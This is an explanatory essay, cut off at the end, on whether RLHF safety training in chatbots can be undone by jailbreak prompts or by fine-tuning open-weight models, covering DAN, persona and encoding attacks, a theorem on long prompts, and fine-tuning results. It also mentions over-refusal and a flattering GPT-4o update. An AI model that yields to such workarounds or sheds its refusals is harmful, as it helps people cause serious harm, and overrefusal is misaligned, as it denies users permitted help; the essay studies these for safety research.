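# Whether safety training from human feedback can be undone by prompts or by changing an open-weight model

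## How a chatbot learns to refuse

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Developers do it late, after the model has learned to continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude learned to refuse mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Since 2022 users have found prompts that get around these refusals, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can remove the refusals through further training. Whether safety training has to start earlier depends on what RLHF changes in a model and what it leaves in place.

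### The base model

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 draws, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the 200 probabilities.

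The weights that determine those probabilities are numbers that set the strength of the connections between the network's units. A large model has billions of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, produces a base model. It uses text from across the internet and adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

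A base model is trained to continue text, so it may not answer a question. When researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options, as an exam paper might. The next-token prediction objective has no term for harm, so a base model also continues a dangerous question in whatever way similar text usually continues.

The training that turns this network into an assistant is called post-training. By 2026, much of it rewards models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. No such check exists for whether a refusal was right, so developers have relied on human judgement for that.

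### Three steps of human feedback

Researchers first used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, and later to train models that summarized text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to the full range of requests that OpenAI's customers were sending to GPT-3. They named the resulting models InstructGPT.

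A team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, meaning that they continued its training on this much smaller dataset (about 13,000 prompts).

Next came comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine answers generated by the models. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and the researchers used every pair to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss that training tries to make small is

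loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that a person would prefer y₁. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when y₁ scores 3 points higher. Only the gap affects the loss, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

In the last step the model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed too far, this goes wrong: the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a model trained hard against it finds text that scores well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Leaving aside an extra term they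 used to preserve general skills, training maximises

average reward − β · KL( p ‖ p₀ )

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the model it started from, and KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, one draws answers from p and averages log(p/p₀). It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient β sets the price of departure. In InstructGPT it was 0.02, and p₀ was the model fine-tuned on example answers. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference gave similar results.

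Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The training was effective enough that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

InstructGPT did not learn to refuse, which Ouyang and colleagues left to later work. While labelling training data, contractors were told to put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness. As a result, the models followed instructions in most cases even where doing so could cause harm, which the researchers called perhaps their models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

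For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons from crowdworkers. In one, workers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into something harmful and picked the *more harmful* reply, which training then treated as the one to avoid. The core dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons. Models trained on both sets were much harder to provoke than models trained on helpfulness alone, so the refusals came from a distinct and fairly small body of data.

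Refusing was also easy for models to learn, maybe too easy. Bai and colleagues observed that a model could score well on a harmful prompt just by recognising the request as harmful and giving a stock reply that it can't answer. Some of their earlier models overlearned this and recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure, a fault the team reduced by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Because workers had always marked the worse reply, the data showed the model what to avoid but not what a thoughtful response to a dangerous request would look like. Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), replaced the human judgements of harmlessness with a model's, but kept the scheme of comparisons, reward and reinforcement learning.

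### Rare, but never impossible

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For each prompt x, the best possible trained model gives an answer y the probability

p(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) has it line by line. Call the right-hand side q. Some rearranging turns the objective into β · log Z(x) − β · KL( p ‖ q ). Training has no influence on the first part. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, and that happens only when p equals q.

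Training of this kind scales the probability an answer had before up or down according to its reward. Suppose a base model complies with some harmful request 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, the reward for refusing is 3 higher than for complying, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the ratio of refusals to compliances by exp(3/0.5) = exp(6), or about 403. The relative weights become 0.8 for complying and 0.2 × 403, or about 80.7, for refusing, so compliance falls to 0.8/81.5, just under 1%.

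The training objective itself keeps the probability of a compliant answer above zero. Removing the last 1% would gain about 0.029 in average reward but add about 0.034 in penalty. A larger reward gap or a smaller penalty weight β reduces the remaining probability (halving β brings it to roughly 1 in 40,000) but never eliminates it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves as a corollary that if the starting model gives every option some probability, the optimum does too. At 1%, someone who sends the same request a hundred times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

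In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of new evidence and rescales the result. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. In the example, human feedback amounts to evidence of 403 to 1 in favour of refusing, set against prior odds of 4 to 1 in favour of complying. Because this evidence is finite, it can make complying unlikely but can't reduce its probability to zero.

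Korbak and colleagues describe a different target, a hard ban, which gives every forbidden text probability zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Such a ban needs a rule that sorts all possible texts into allowed and forbidden, which is feasible for a list of swear words but much harder for harmful advice. If the penalty is simply dropped, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and the model loses the variety and fluency that made it useful.

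The formula describes real training only loosely. Bai and colleagues set their penalty coefficient, β, at 0.001, thought it had very little effect during most of training, and suspected they could have done without it. Under the formula, a β that small and a reward gap of 3 would make compliance rarer than one in e^2998, which in practice means never, but their training stopped far short of that optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the more general point that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Most practical methods still include a penalty, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

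I would not lean on the exact percentages, then, and the argument doesn't need them.

Whether training uses a penalty or stops early, the trained model ends up close to the starting model. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model, as would be expected if the changes were small. They wondered whether RLHF teaches new skills or mostly concentrates a model on part of what it could already do.

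The formula also applies to each prompt separately. A refusal may lead by 3 points on a plainly worded request but by much less on an odd one, because reward models become unreliable on text unlike their training data. If the lead is 0.5 and everything else in the example is unchanged, compliance is back at about 60%. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and Wies (2023) proved a related result within their own formal model, that if training weakens a behaviour without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out.

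### What "undone" can mean

People who say that someone has undone a model's safety training may mean any of three things.

A user may have *evaded* the safety training by finding an input, known as a prompt workaround or jailbreak, that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still refuses the next person who asks plainly.

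Someone can also remove a model's refusal behavior by changing its weights, for instance by fine-tuning it on new examples. The altered copy then complies with ordinarily worded requests that the original would have refused, no matter who is using it. Changes to the weights or to the network's internal activations count as tampering if they weaken the safeguards, even unintentionally.

In the remaining case, the person is running the base model, which never had any safety training to undo. In the worked example, this is the model that complies 80% of the time.

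Whether a person can change a model or only prompt it depends on their access. Users of a hosted model send text to the provider's computers and receive text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them privately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also describes intermediate arrangements, such as release only to approved researchers.

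A user of a hosted model can ordinarily attempt only evasion. The main exception is when the provider sells fine-tuning as a service. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several demonstrations of tampering used such services. Even then, the provider runs the training and can inspect the data. Someone who has the weights can attempt both evasion and removal, and can run the base model too if the developer has published it. They can also switch off any separate filter that screens the model's inputs and outputs, because it runs on their own machine.

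Providers of hosted models can monitor use, close accounts, repair a weakness or withdraw the model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and in some cases encouraging of self-harm. The company went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. In its *gpt oss model card*, OpenAI acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to bypass their refusals, and that the company could not add protections or revoke access afterwards.

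In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that providing access to a model through a provider lets the provider monitor use and exclude abusers, but reduces transparency and leaves a few organisations to decide what everyone else may do with the technology.

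## 2022 and 2023: users talk chatbots out of their rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 with a warning that it would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and users got past its safety training in less than a day. In the earliest versions, asking the chatbot to ignore its rules could be enough, as Getahun reported in *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023). Other users asked it to play a character who had no rules. Researchers at Anthropic had already found in 2022 that role play could draw harmful text out of their own assistant.

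The best-known character was DAN, short for "do anything now". According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a 22-year-old college student posted the DAN prompt on Reddit in December 2022. Within days, some users found that it no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI was blocking it, so they changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as numbered versions. Version 5, which was out by February 2023, added an empty threat against the chatbot. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the newspaper that such models don't think and only work out which word is most likely to come next. By the newspaper's own account, the chatbot acted afraid and complied because that is a plausible response to a threat.

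OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but it was changing the model. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, written less than a week after the release, already lists one method as partly patched, and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, said in December that the company was updating ChatGPT every week. According to a March 2023 MIT Technology Review passage quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI used one chatbot to generate attacks on another and added the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data. This method, called adversarial training, covers only the kinds of attack that a person or a program has already come up with.

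OpenAI also counted on the public to find weaknesses in its models. Its president, Greg Brockman, called "democratized red teaming", or letting the public attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, one reason for deploying the models, according to Freethink's *How ChatGPT “jailbreakers” are turning off the AI’s safety switch*. By May 2023, several developers were working with the US government on a public test of their models by thousands of hackers, as Fortune reported in *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023).

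In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how well the patching had worked. They collected 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, 1,405 of which users had labelled as workarounds. Most of the 803 accounts that posted workarounds posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The researchers then combined the workarounds with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. With each of the five mostSuccessful prompts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered 95% of the questions. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. Across the six models in the study, the workarounds succeeded most often on questions about political lobbying and legal opinions, so not all of the answers were dangerous.

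In November 2023 OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT, on which about 71% of the jailbreak prompts had a success rate below 10%. Shen and colleagues then lightly reworded the most effective prompts, which raised the success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The update had apparently made the model, or some filter around it, react more to familiar wording than to the question in the prompt. The researchers also tried three separate filters, which did little better. The best of them lowered the success rate by 9.1 percentage points.

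### Two explanations

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations for why some prompts get chatbots to break their rules, and used those explanations to design new workarounds.

They called one *competing objectives*. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. On most prompts these aims don't conflict. A workaround can make them conflict by adding harmless-looking instructions about the form of the answer to a harmful request, so that an ordinary refusal would break those instructions. Because developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, the model tends to follow them and starts its answer in a way that refusals almost never start. Pretraining then makes the model more likely to keep answering, because text that has begun to answer a question seldom breaks off to refuse. Persona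 prompts work partly in the same way, through dense instructions on how to play the character.

*Mismatched generalisation* happens because safety training uses far less data than pretraining. Pretraining covers a large part of the internet, and a big model learns from it to read encoded text, rare languages and odd file formats. Safety training data is mostly ordinary prose, so the model may be able to read a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

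To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. These made for a hard test because the companies had used such examples to inform safety training. The researchers tried 30 prompting methods, including a control that sent the request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They had only ordinary chat access and labelled every response by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the response was harmful and on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

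| Share of 32 harmful requests answered | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| The most effective persona prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Request and answer in a text encoding | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Simple methods usually worked on a minority of requests. Combinations did much better, and the best succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude. To check that they hadn't fitted the methods to the 32 requests, the researchers tested the three strongest on 317 new requests that both models refused when asked plainly. At least one of the three succeeded on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

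The better evidence for competing objectives comes from small changes to single prompts. GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 requests when the prompt told it to begin with a compliant opening, but only 2 when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It answered 8 when told not to use the usual phrases of a refusal, and none when those instructions were reversed. The numbers are small, but both differences were in the predicted direction.

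In the case of mismatched generalisation, GPT-4's greater capability created a weakness that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't have. GPT-4 could read encoded requests and answered about a third of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted them because it couldn't read them, and 91% of its responses were neither a refusal nor an answer.

Targeted training protected Claude v1.3 against one class of prompt but not others. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play, and it answered almost no requests made inside one. It even refused a harmless control question in that setting, so the training also made it somewhat less helpful. Each of the 32 requests still got through by some other method.

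Wei and colleagues could observe these models only from outside, so they had at best indirect evidence of what safety training had changed inside them. Their explanations are still used but remain unsettled. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) said the reasons for such failures were still not sufficiently understood, and tried to make the two categories more precise. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation from compound attacks, which combine methods that a model can resist individually.

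### Safeguards as capable as the model

If both explanations are right, larger models won't fix the problem by themselves. More data and parameters give a model more skills, and each new skill gives users another way to write a request. *Jailbroken* gives the example of a cipher that GPT-4 couldn't reliably follow but a successor might.

The researchers concluded from this that safeguards probably need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity. A simple filter that can't decode a message can't detect that it is dangerous, while the large model behind the filter decodes it easily. Human labellers also struggle with disguised text. Parity may be necessary, but it clearly isn't sufficient, because GPT-4 could use its full capability to judge the encoded requests and still answered a third of them. A safeguard also has to apply its understanding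 of a request when deciding whether to refuse.

*Jailbroken* attributes the problem of competing objectives to the training objective itself. InstructGPT's RLHF objective penalises distance from the starting model and includes a term for predicting pretraining text, so safety competes with both even during safety training. The paper suggests that a full solution might need to incorporate human values from pretraining onwards. The penalty can't fully explain the problem, since Anthropic's had so little effect, but the pretraining term would still compete with safety without it.

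### A theorem about long prompts

Patching works on one prompt or one class of prompts at a time. Wolf and colleagues asked whether any amount of training that merely makes bad behaviour rare could leave no working prompt at all. Their proof treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

Here P(s) is the probability that the model gives to a text s, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and the good component, and α is the weight of the bad component before the user has typed anything. A prompt shifts this weight by Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad component are

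α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

so any text that is more typical of the bad component than of the good one raises them.

Suppose α is 0.001, so the odds of the bad component start at 1 to 999, and each token of the prompt is about 1.105 times as probable under the bad component as under the good one. Each token then adds ln 1.105, or about 0.1, to the log odds of the bad component. Reaching even odds takes an increase of ln 999, or about 6.9, which requires about 69 tokens. The bad component has 9% of the weight after 46 tokens and 99% after 115. Reducing α a thousandfold, to one in a million, only doubles the number of tokens needed for even odds, from 69 to 138.

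Wolf and colleagues count evidence by the sentence and score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. If the two components differ by more than β nats per sentence on average, however long the text gets, their theorem guarantees a prompt of

(1/β) · ( log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 )

sentences that brings the model's average score to within ε of the bad component's own. To prove it, imagine drawing many texts of n sentences from the bad component. The logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages more than βn over these texts, so at least one text must exceed βn. Using that text as the prompt multiplies the odds by more than e^(βn). Once the odds are lopsided enough, the model's next sentence is distributed almost as if the bad component were writing alone. With the toy numbers, counting tokens instead of sentences and setting ε to 0.1, the formula gives 106 tokens.

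In the theorem, the prompt makes the model behave like its bad component, so if that component complies only 60% of the time, the model will also comply only about 60% of the time. A commenter on the essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* at first overstated the theorem as a proof that some prompt can push any possible behaviour arbitrarily close to certainty, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper.

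Common defences make the prompt guaranteed by the theorem longer, but they don't rule it out. If the developer puts fixed safety instructions before the user's text, the required length grows roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. If the system generates n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the guaranteed prompt is longer by (log n)/β tokens, or 46 tokens for 100 answers in the toy case. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the user's text has to outweigh them.

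In experiments, about three sentences of prompting changed the behaviour of Llama 2 13B chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, which was close to what the theory predicted. The behaviours were mild, such as disagreeable statements about oneself, so the result doesn't show that three sentences would extract dangerous instructions. The researchers also couldn't isolate the model's actual bad component, so they used a separately fine-tuned model in its place.

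In the same experiments, β was about five times larger in the version with RLHF than in the base model. Wolf and colleagues offer the open conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. For example, if training cut α from 0.1 to 0.001 but raised the evidence per token from 0.02 to 0.1 nat, the behaviour would become a hundred times rarer, yet the number of tokens needed for even odds would fall from 110 to 69.

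### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the model can be written as a mixture of two components, which is true of any model. Its stronger assumption is that the components stay distinguishable, with each further sentence of the prompt adding evidence at a steady rate. If the evidence per sentence shrinks as the prompt gets longer, the required length grows faster than the formula suggests. The theorem also needs α to be above zero. Ordinary RLHF leaves it above zero, but the theorem would not apply to a model that gave a behaviour no probability.

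The larger gap in the argument is that a prompt can exist without anyone being able to find it. The proof takes its prompt from the bad component, which users of a hosted model can't sample from. Another commenter on the essay compared this to cryptography, where every lock can be opened with the right password and security depends on making the password too hard to discover. The comparison is fair, and it means that we have to measure how hard such prompts are to find. In 2022 and 2023 they were easy to find. A student found DAN by trial and error, and light rewording was enough to revive prompts that OpenAI had patched.

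The theorem also concerns a model on its own with its weights fixed. A hosted service can limit the length of prompts, and it can screen prompts before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. If the screen is a language model, some prompts may get past it too, but an attacker then needs one prompt that defeats both the screen and the model.

### A missing assistant or a reversed one

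The mathematics doesn't specify what the bad component is. It could be the base model, which reappears when the prompt displaces the assistant. In that case, a workaround undoes the training for that conversation. It could also be a villainous version of the assistant, in which case most of the training is still in effect.

These readings predict different behaviour. A base model continues whatever text it receives and has none of the assistant's habits. In informal tests, GPT-4 kept those habits when given popular persona prompts. It didn't drift into completing random web pages, and it still couldn't write poems that don't rhyme, a well-known quirk of RLHF-trained models. When the tester pointed out the rhymes, it admitted the mistake and rhymed again. The persona prompts changed little except what the assistant was willing to talk about.

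People call this reversal the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of the video-game character Luigi. The name comes from a 2023 essay by Cleo Nardo, which Wolf and colleagues cite for the idea that a language model is a blend of many characters. Training that defines a helpful and harmless character in detail also defines its opposite, and a short prompt may be enough to bring it out. The conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour easier to single out would fit this explanation well.

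I find the reversed reading more convincing for persona prompts, although the evidence is thin. That reading doesn't apply to every workaround. A model that answers an encoded request still seems to be the usual assistant, not a villain, and is helping with a request that its safety training didn't cover. One commenter on the essay recalled a long, meaningless input that made GPT-4 behave more like a base model, which would be a real case of a prompt undoing safety training.

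An attacker may well prefer the reversed assistant. It still follows instructions and explains things clearly, which a base model does only erratically.

### Whether the model learned the wrong goal

Some researchers see workarounds as evidence of *inner misalignment*, in which a model trained to behave well has learned some other objective that produces the same behaviour in training but different behaviour when conditions change. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues that this has already happened in chatbots.

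The essay considers only flagrant requests, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. No labeller ever marked such an answer as good, so the feedback used in training was correct. The model was trained on enough text to predict that people would condemn the answer, and it can apparently predict this even while giving it. Companies have had strong commercial reasons to prevent such answers, but for years users have found new workarounds after each patch. The essay concludes that models learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people do serious harm, and that these substitutes give the right result only on inputs like those in training.

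The essay disputes the view that alignment will come more or less by default because human values are so common in the training data that capable models converge on them. A rule against helping with obvious, serious harm is simple, appears throughout human writing, and is heavily reinforced after pretraining. The essay argues that if any value were going to take hold by default, it should have been this one.

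One reply is that goals belong to the many characters a language model can produce, not to the model itself. The helpful assistant may be well aligned even when DAN, a different character, answers the question. The essay's author accepted much of this but pointed out that people need the whole system to be safe. Alignment by default would require that it be easy both to train a good character and to make it dominate under pressure, and persona prompts are strong evidence against the second.

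Another reply is that the assistant is gullible. Many workarounds tell a false story in which answering would be right. An assistant that believes the story and helps is mistaken about the facts, but its values may be sound. The success of such stories even suggests that the model has absorbed some human morality, since otherwise a moral excuse would make no difference. A defender of the essay responded that other workarounds tell no story and are gibberish to a human reader. The defender added that we would call a person unethical if they let mere talk persuade them to commit a murder they knew to be wrong.

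The dispute depends partly on which workarounds are considered. The small changes that Wei and colleagues made to their prompts are useful here because they involved neither a false story nor a new character. GPT-4 answered 7 requests or 2, depending on how the prompt told it to begin its reply. A model that reliably applied the rule against helping with harm wouldn't be so sensitive to an opening phrase, and to that extent the essay is right that training taught something narrower. But a habit of refusing based on surface features of the text would explain the result just as well as a rival goal. Telling the two apart would require looking inside the network, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released the weights of the tested models.

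## 2023: released weights make the base model and fine-tuning available to anyone

Meta's model weights became available for anyone to inspect, run and change in 2023, the first time against the company's plan. On 24 February Meta announced LLaMA, four base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case (Meta, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Anyone could now download it, tamper with it and use it as they liked, as Guzman (2023) wrote in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*.

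The leak mattered because LLaMA was good for its size. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the version with 13 billion parameters outperformed GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger. So people without a large computing budget could run and retrain a model that capable. And since LLaMA was a base model, it had no safety training to get around.

Meta (2023) deliberately released the next generation, Llama 2, in July, free for research and commercial use. It had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version. Llama 2 came in three sizes, each as a base model and as a chat model that had gone through RLHF. Meta held back a fourth size because it hadn't had time to test it enough for safety.

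*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on a standard test for hateful text about demographic groups, the base models produced toxic output 21% to 26% of the time and the chat models at most 0.02%. The team had deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data. They argued that filtering it out could erase some demographic groups from the data and would make the model worse at tasks such as detecting hate speech. They also observed that models pretrained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe later. Because of this choice, they said developers should deploy the base model only after significant safety tuning, but anyone who didn't want that tuning could download the base model and use it without it.

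### What a base model does when someone runs it

A base model makes a poor chatbot. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, describe four common results of typing a question into one: it repeats the question, makes up further questions, adds background to the question, or answers in a way people find incoherent or unhelpful. The model replies more reliably when the prompt clearly marks where the question ends and the answer should begin. With only those markers, the smallest Llama 2 base model scored 3.05 out of 5 for helpfulness and 1.57 for safety.

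Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests too. Across the models tested for the post *Base LLMs refuse too*, base versions refused 48% of harmful requests and chat versions refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. Newer base models may have learned this from ChatGPT's refusals, which were widespread on the web by the time developers collected the training text. Readers of the post also questioned whether some of the "base" models had really had no assistant training.

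Copied refusals can't be the whole explanation. Pythia 12B, which was pretrained on an older text collection, refused 13% of harmful requests, though it often wrote nonsense. When the prompt introduced it as a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, many incompetently, according to a follow-up test in the comments on *Base LLMs refuse too*. Human writing contains many examples of people declining to help with crimes, so a base model can predict a refusal, but whether it does depends heavily on who the preceding text suggests is speaking.

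### A thousand examples

Turning a base model into a usable assistant took surprisingly little training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, three quarters of them from online forums and how-to pages. They trained it without reinforcement learning or human comparisons of answers.

Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, also named LIMA, with other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 lower-quality examples.

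Zhou and colleagues took this as support for what they called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment only teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write like a helpful expert, a troll or an exam paper, and post-training makes it write like the helpful expert. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and they found that it was.

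LIMA learned how to refuse from a handful of examples, but it did not reliably recognize when it should. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples showed a toxic or malicious request being declined. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 written with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

### Three examples and no training

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and chat models. They had a chat model answer 1,000 questions, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token in its answers. The two models had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%.

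The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and words that begin an apology, a warning or a refusal. Both models usually agreed on names and facts. The differences were largest near the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

These percentages are easy to overinterpret. In a 200-token answer, the base model would rank a different token first at about 45 positions, and at about 16 of those the chat model's choice wouldn't be in the base model's top three. One of those tokens may decide whether the model refuses or complies. At each position, the base model was also given the chat model's preceding words, so the comparison measures how well it can continue an answer that the chat model began. On its own, it might have written something quite different.

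The second experiment avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues left the base models' weights unchanged and put a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens before each question. The text described a responsible assistant and included three worked examples, one of which showed a constructive response to a morally dubious request. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any training.

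| Scores out of 5 | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, question only | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama 2 7B base, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2 7B base, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B base, question only | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 70B base, three examples | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 4.50 | 5.00 |

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored the answers for helpfulness and its ChatGPT scored them for safety. Their preferences between answers matched those of human judges 87.8% of the time. The safety score covers 200 harmful or provocative requests, all sent plainly, so it doesn't measure how well the prompted model would resist attempts to bypass its refusals.

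The base model could therefore produce most of what a user notices in a safe assistant. This is limited reassurance about misuse, because the safe behaviour in this experiment came from the prompt, and whoever runs the model writes the prompt. With plain examples in place of the carefully written ones, the 7B model's safety score reached only 1.97.

### Objections to the hypothesis

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis is vague because nobody had properly defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats". It also points out that supporters had treated different kinds of evidence as if they were the same. Some counted the training examples needed to adapt a model, some counted the parameters that had to change, and others showed that a prompt was enough. A change can be small on one of these measures and large on another.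 The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory.

LIMA and the in-context experiments show that a shallow method can produce something like an aligned model. But as *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) notes, they don't establish that RLHF works in the same shallow way, or how much of its effect is shallow.

Touvron and colleagues thought RLHF was the main reason that language models had come to write better than human annotators on some tasks, since people can recognise answers that are better than any they could write themselves. But they also said that RLHF worked in Llama 2 by gradually removing the worst answers. That fits Korbak and colleagues' account, in which training reweights answers that were already possible.

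Lin and colleagues said that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need proper training. This caveat matters more now because developers spend much of post-training on those skills. The evidence for the hypothesis is fairly good for ordinary conversation and for plain refusals, which are what matter here. If a few examples can get a model to act as a polite assistant, a few others may be able to change which requests it accepts.

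### Fine-tuning the refusals away

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this on the chat version of Llama 2 7B and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that customers could fine-tune for a fee. They trained each model briefly on a very small set of harmful examples. Then they sent it 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Each rate below is the share of answers that received the worst grade.

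| Worst-grade answers to 330 harmful requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, harmful examples | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmless data | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, harmless data | 0.3% | 16.1% |

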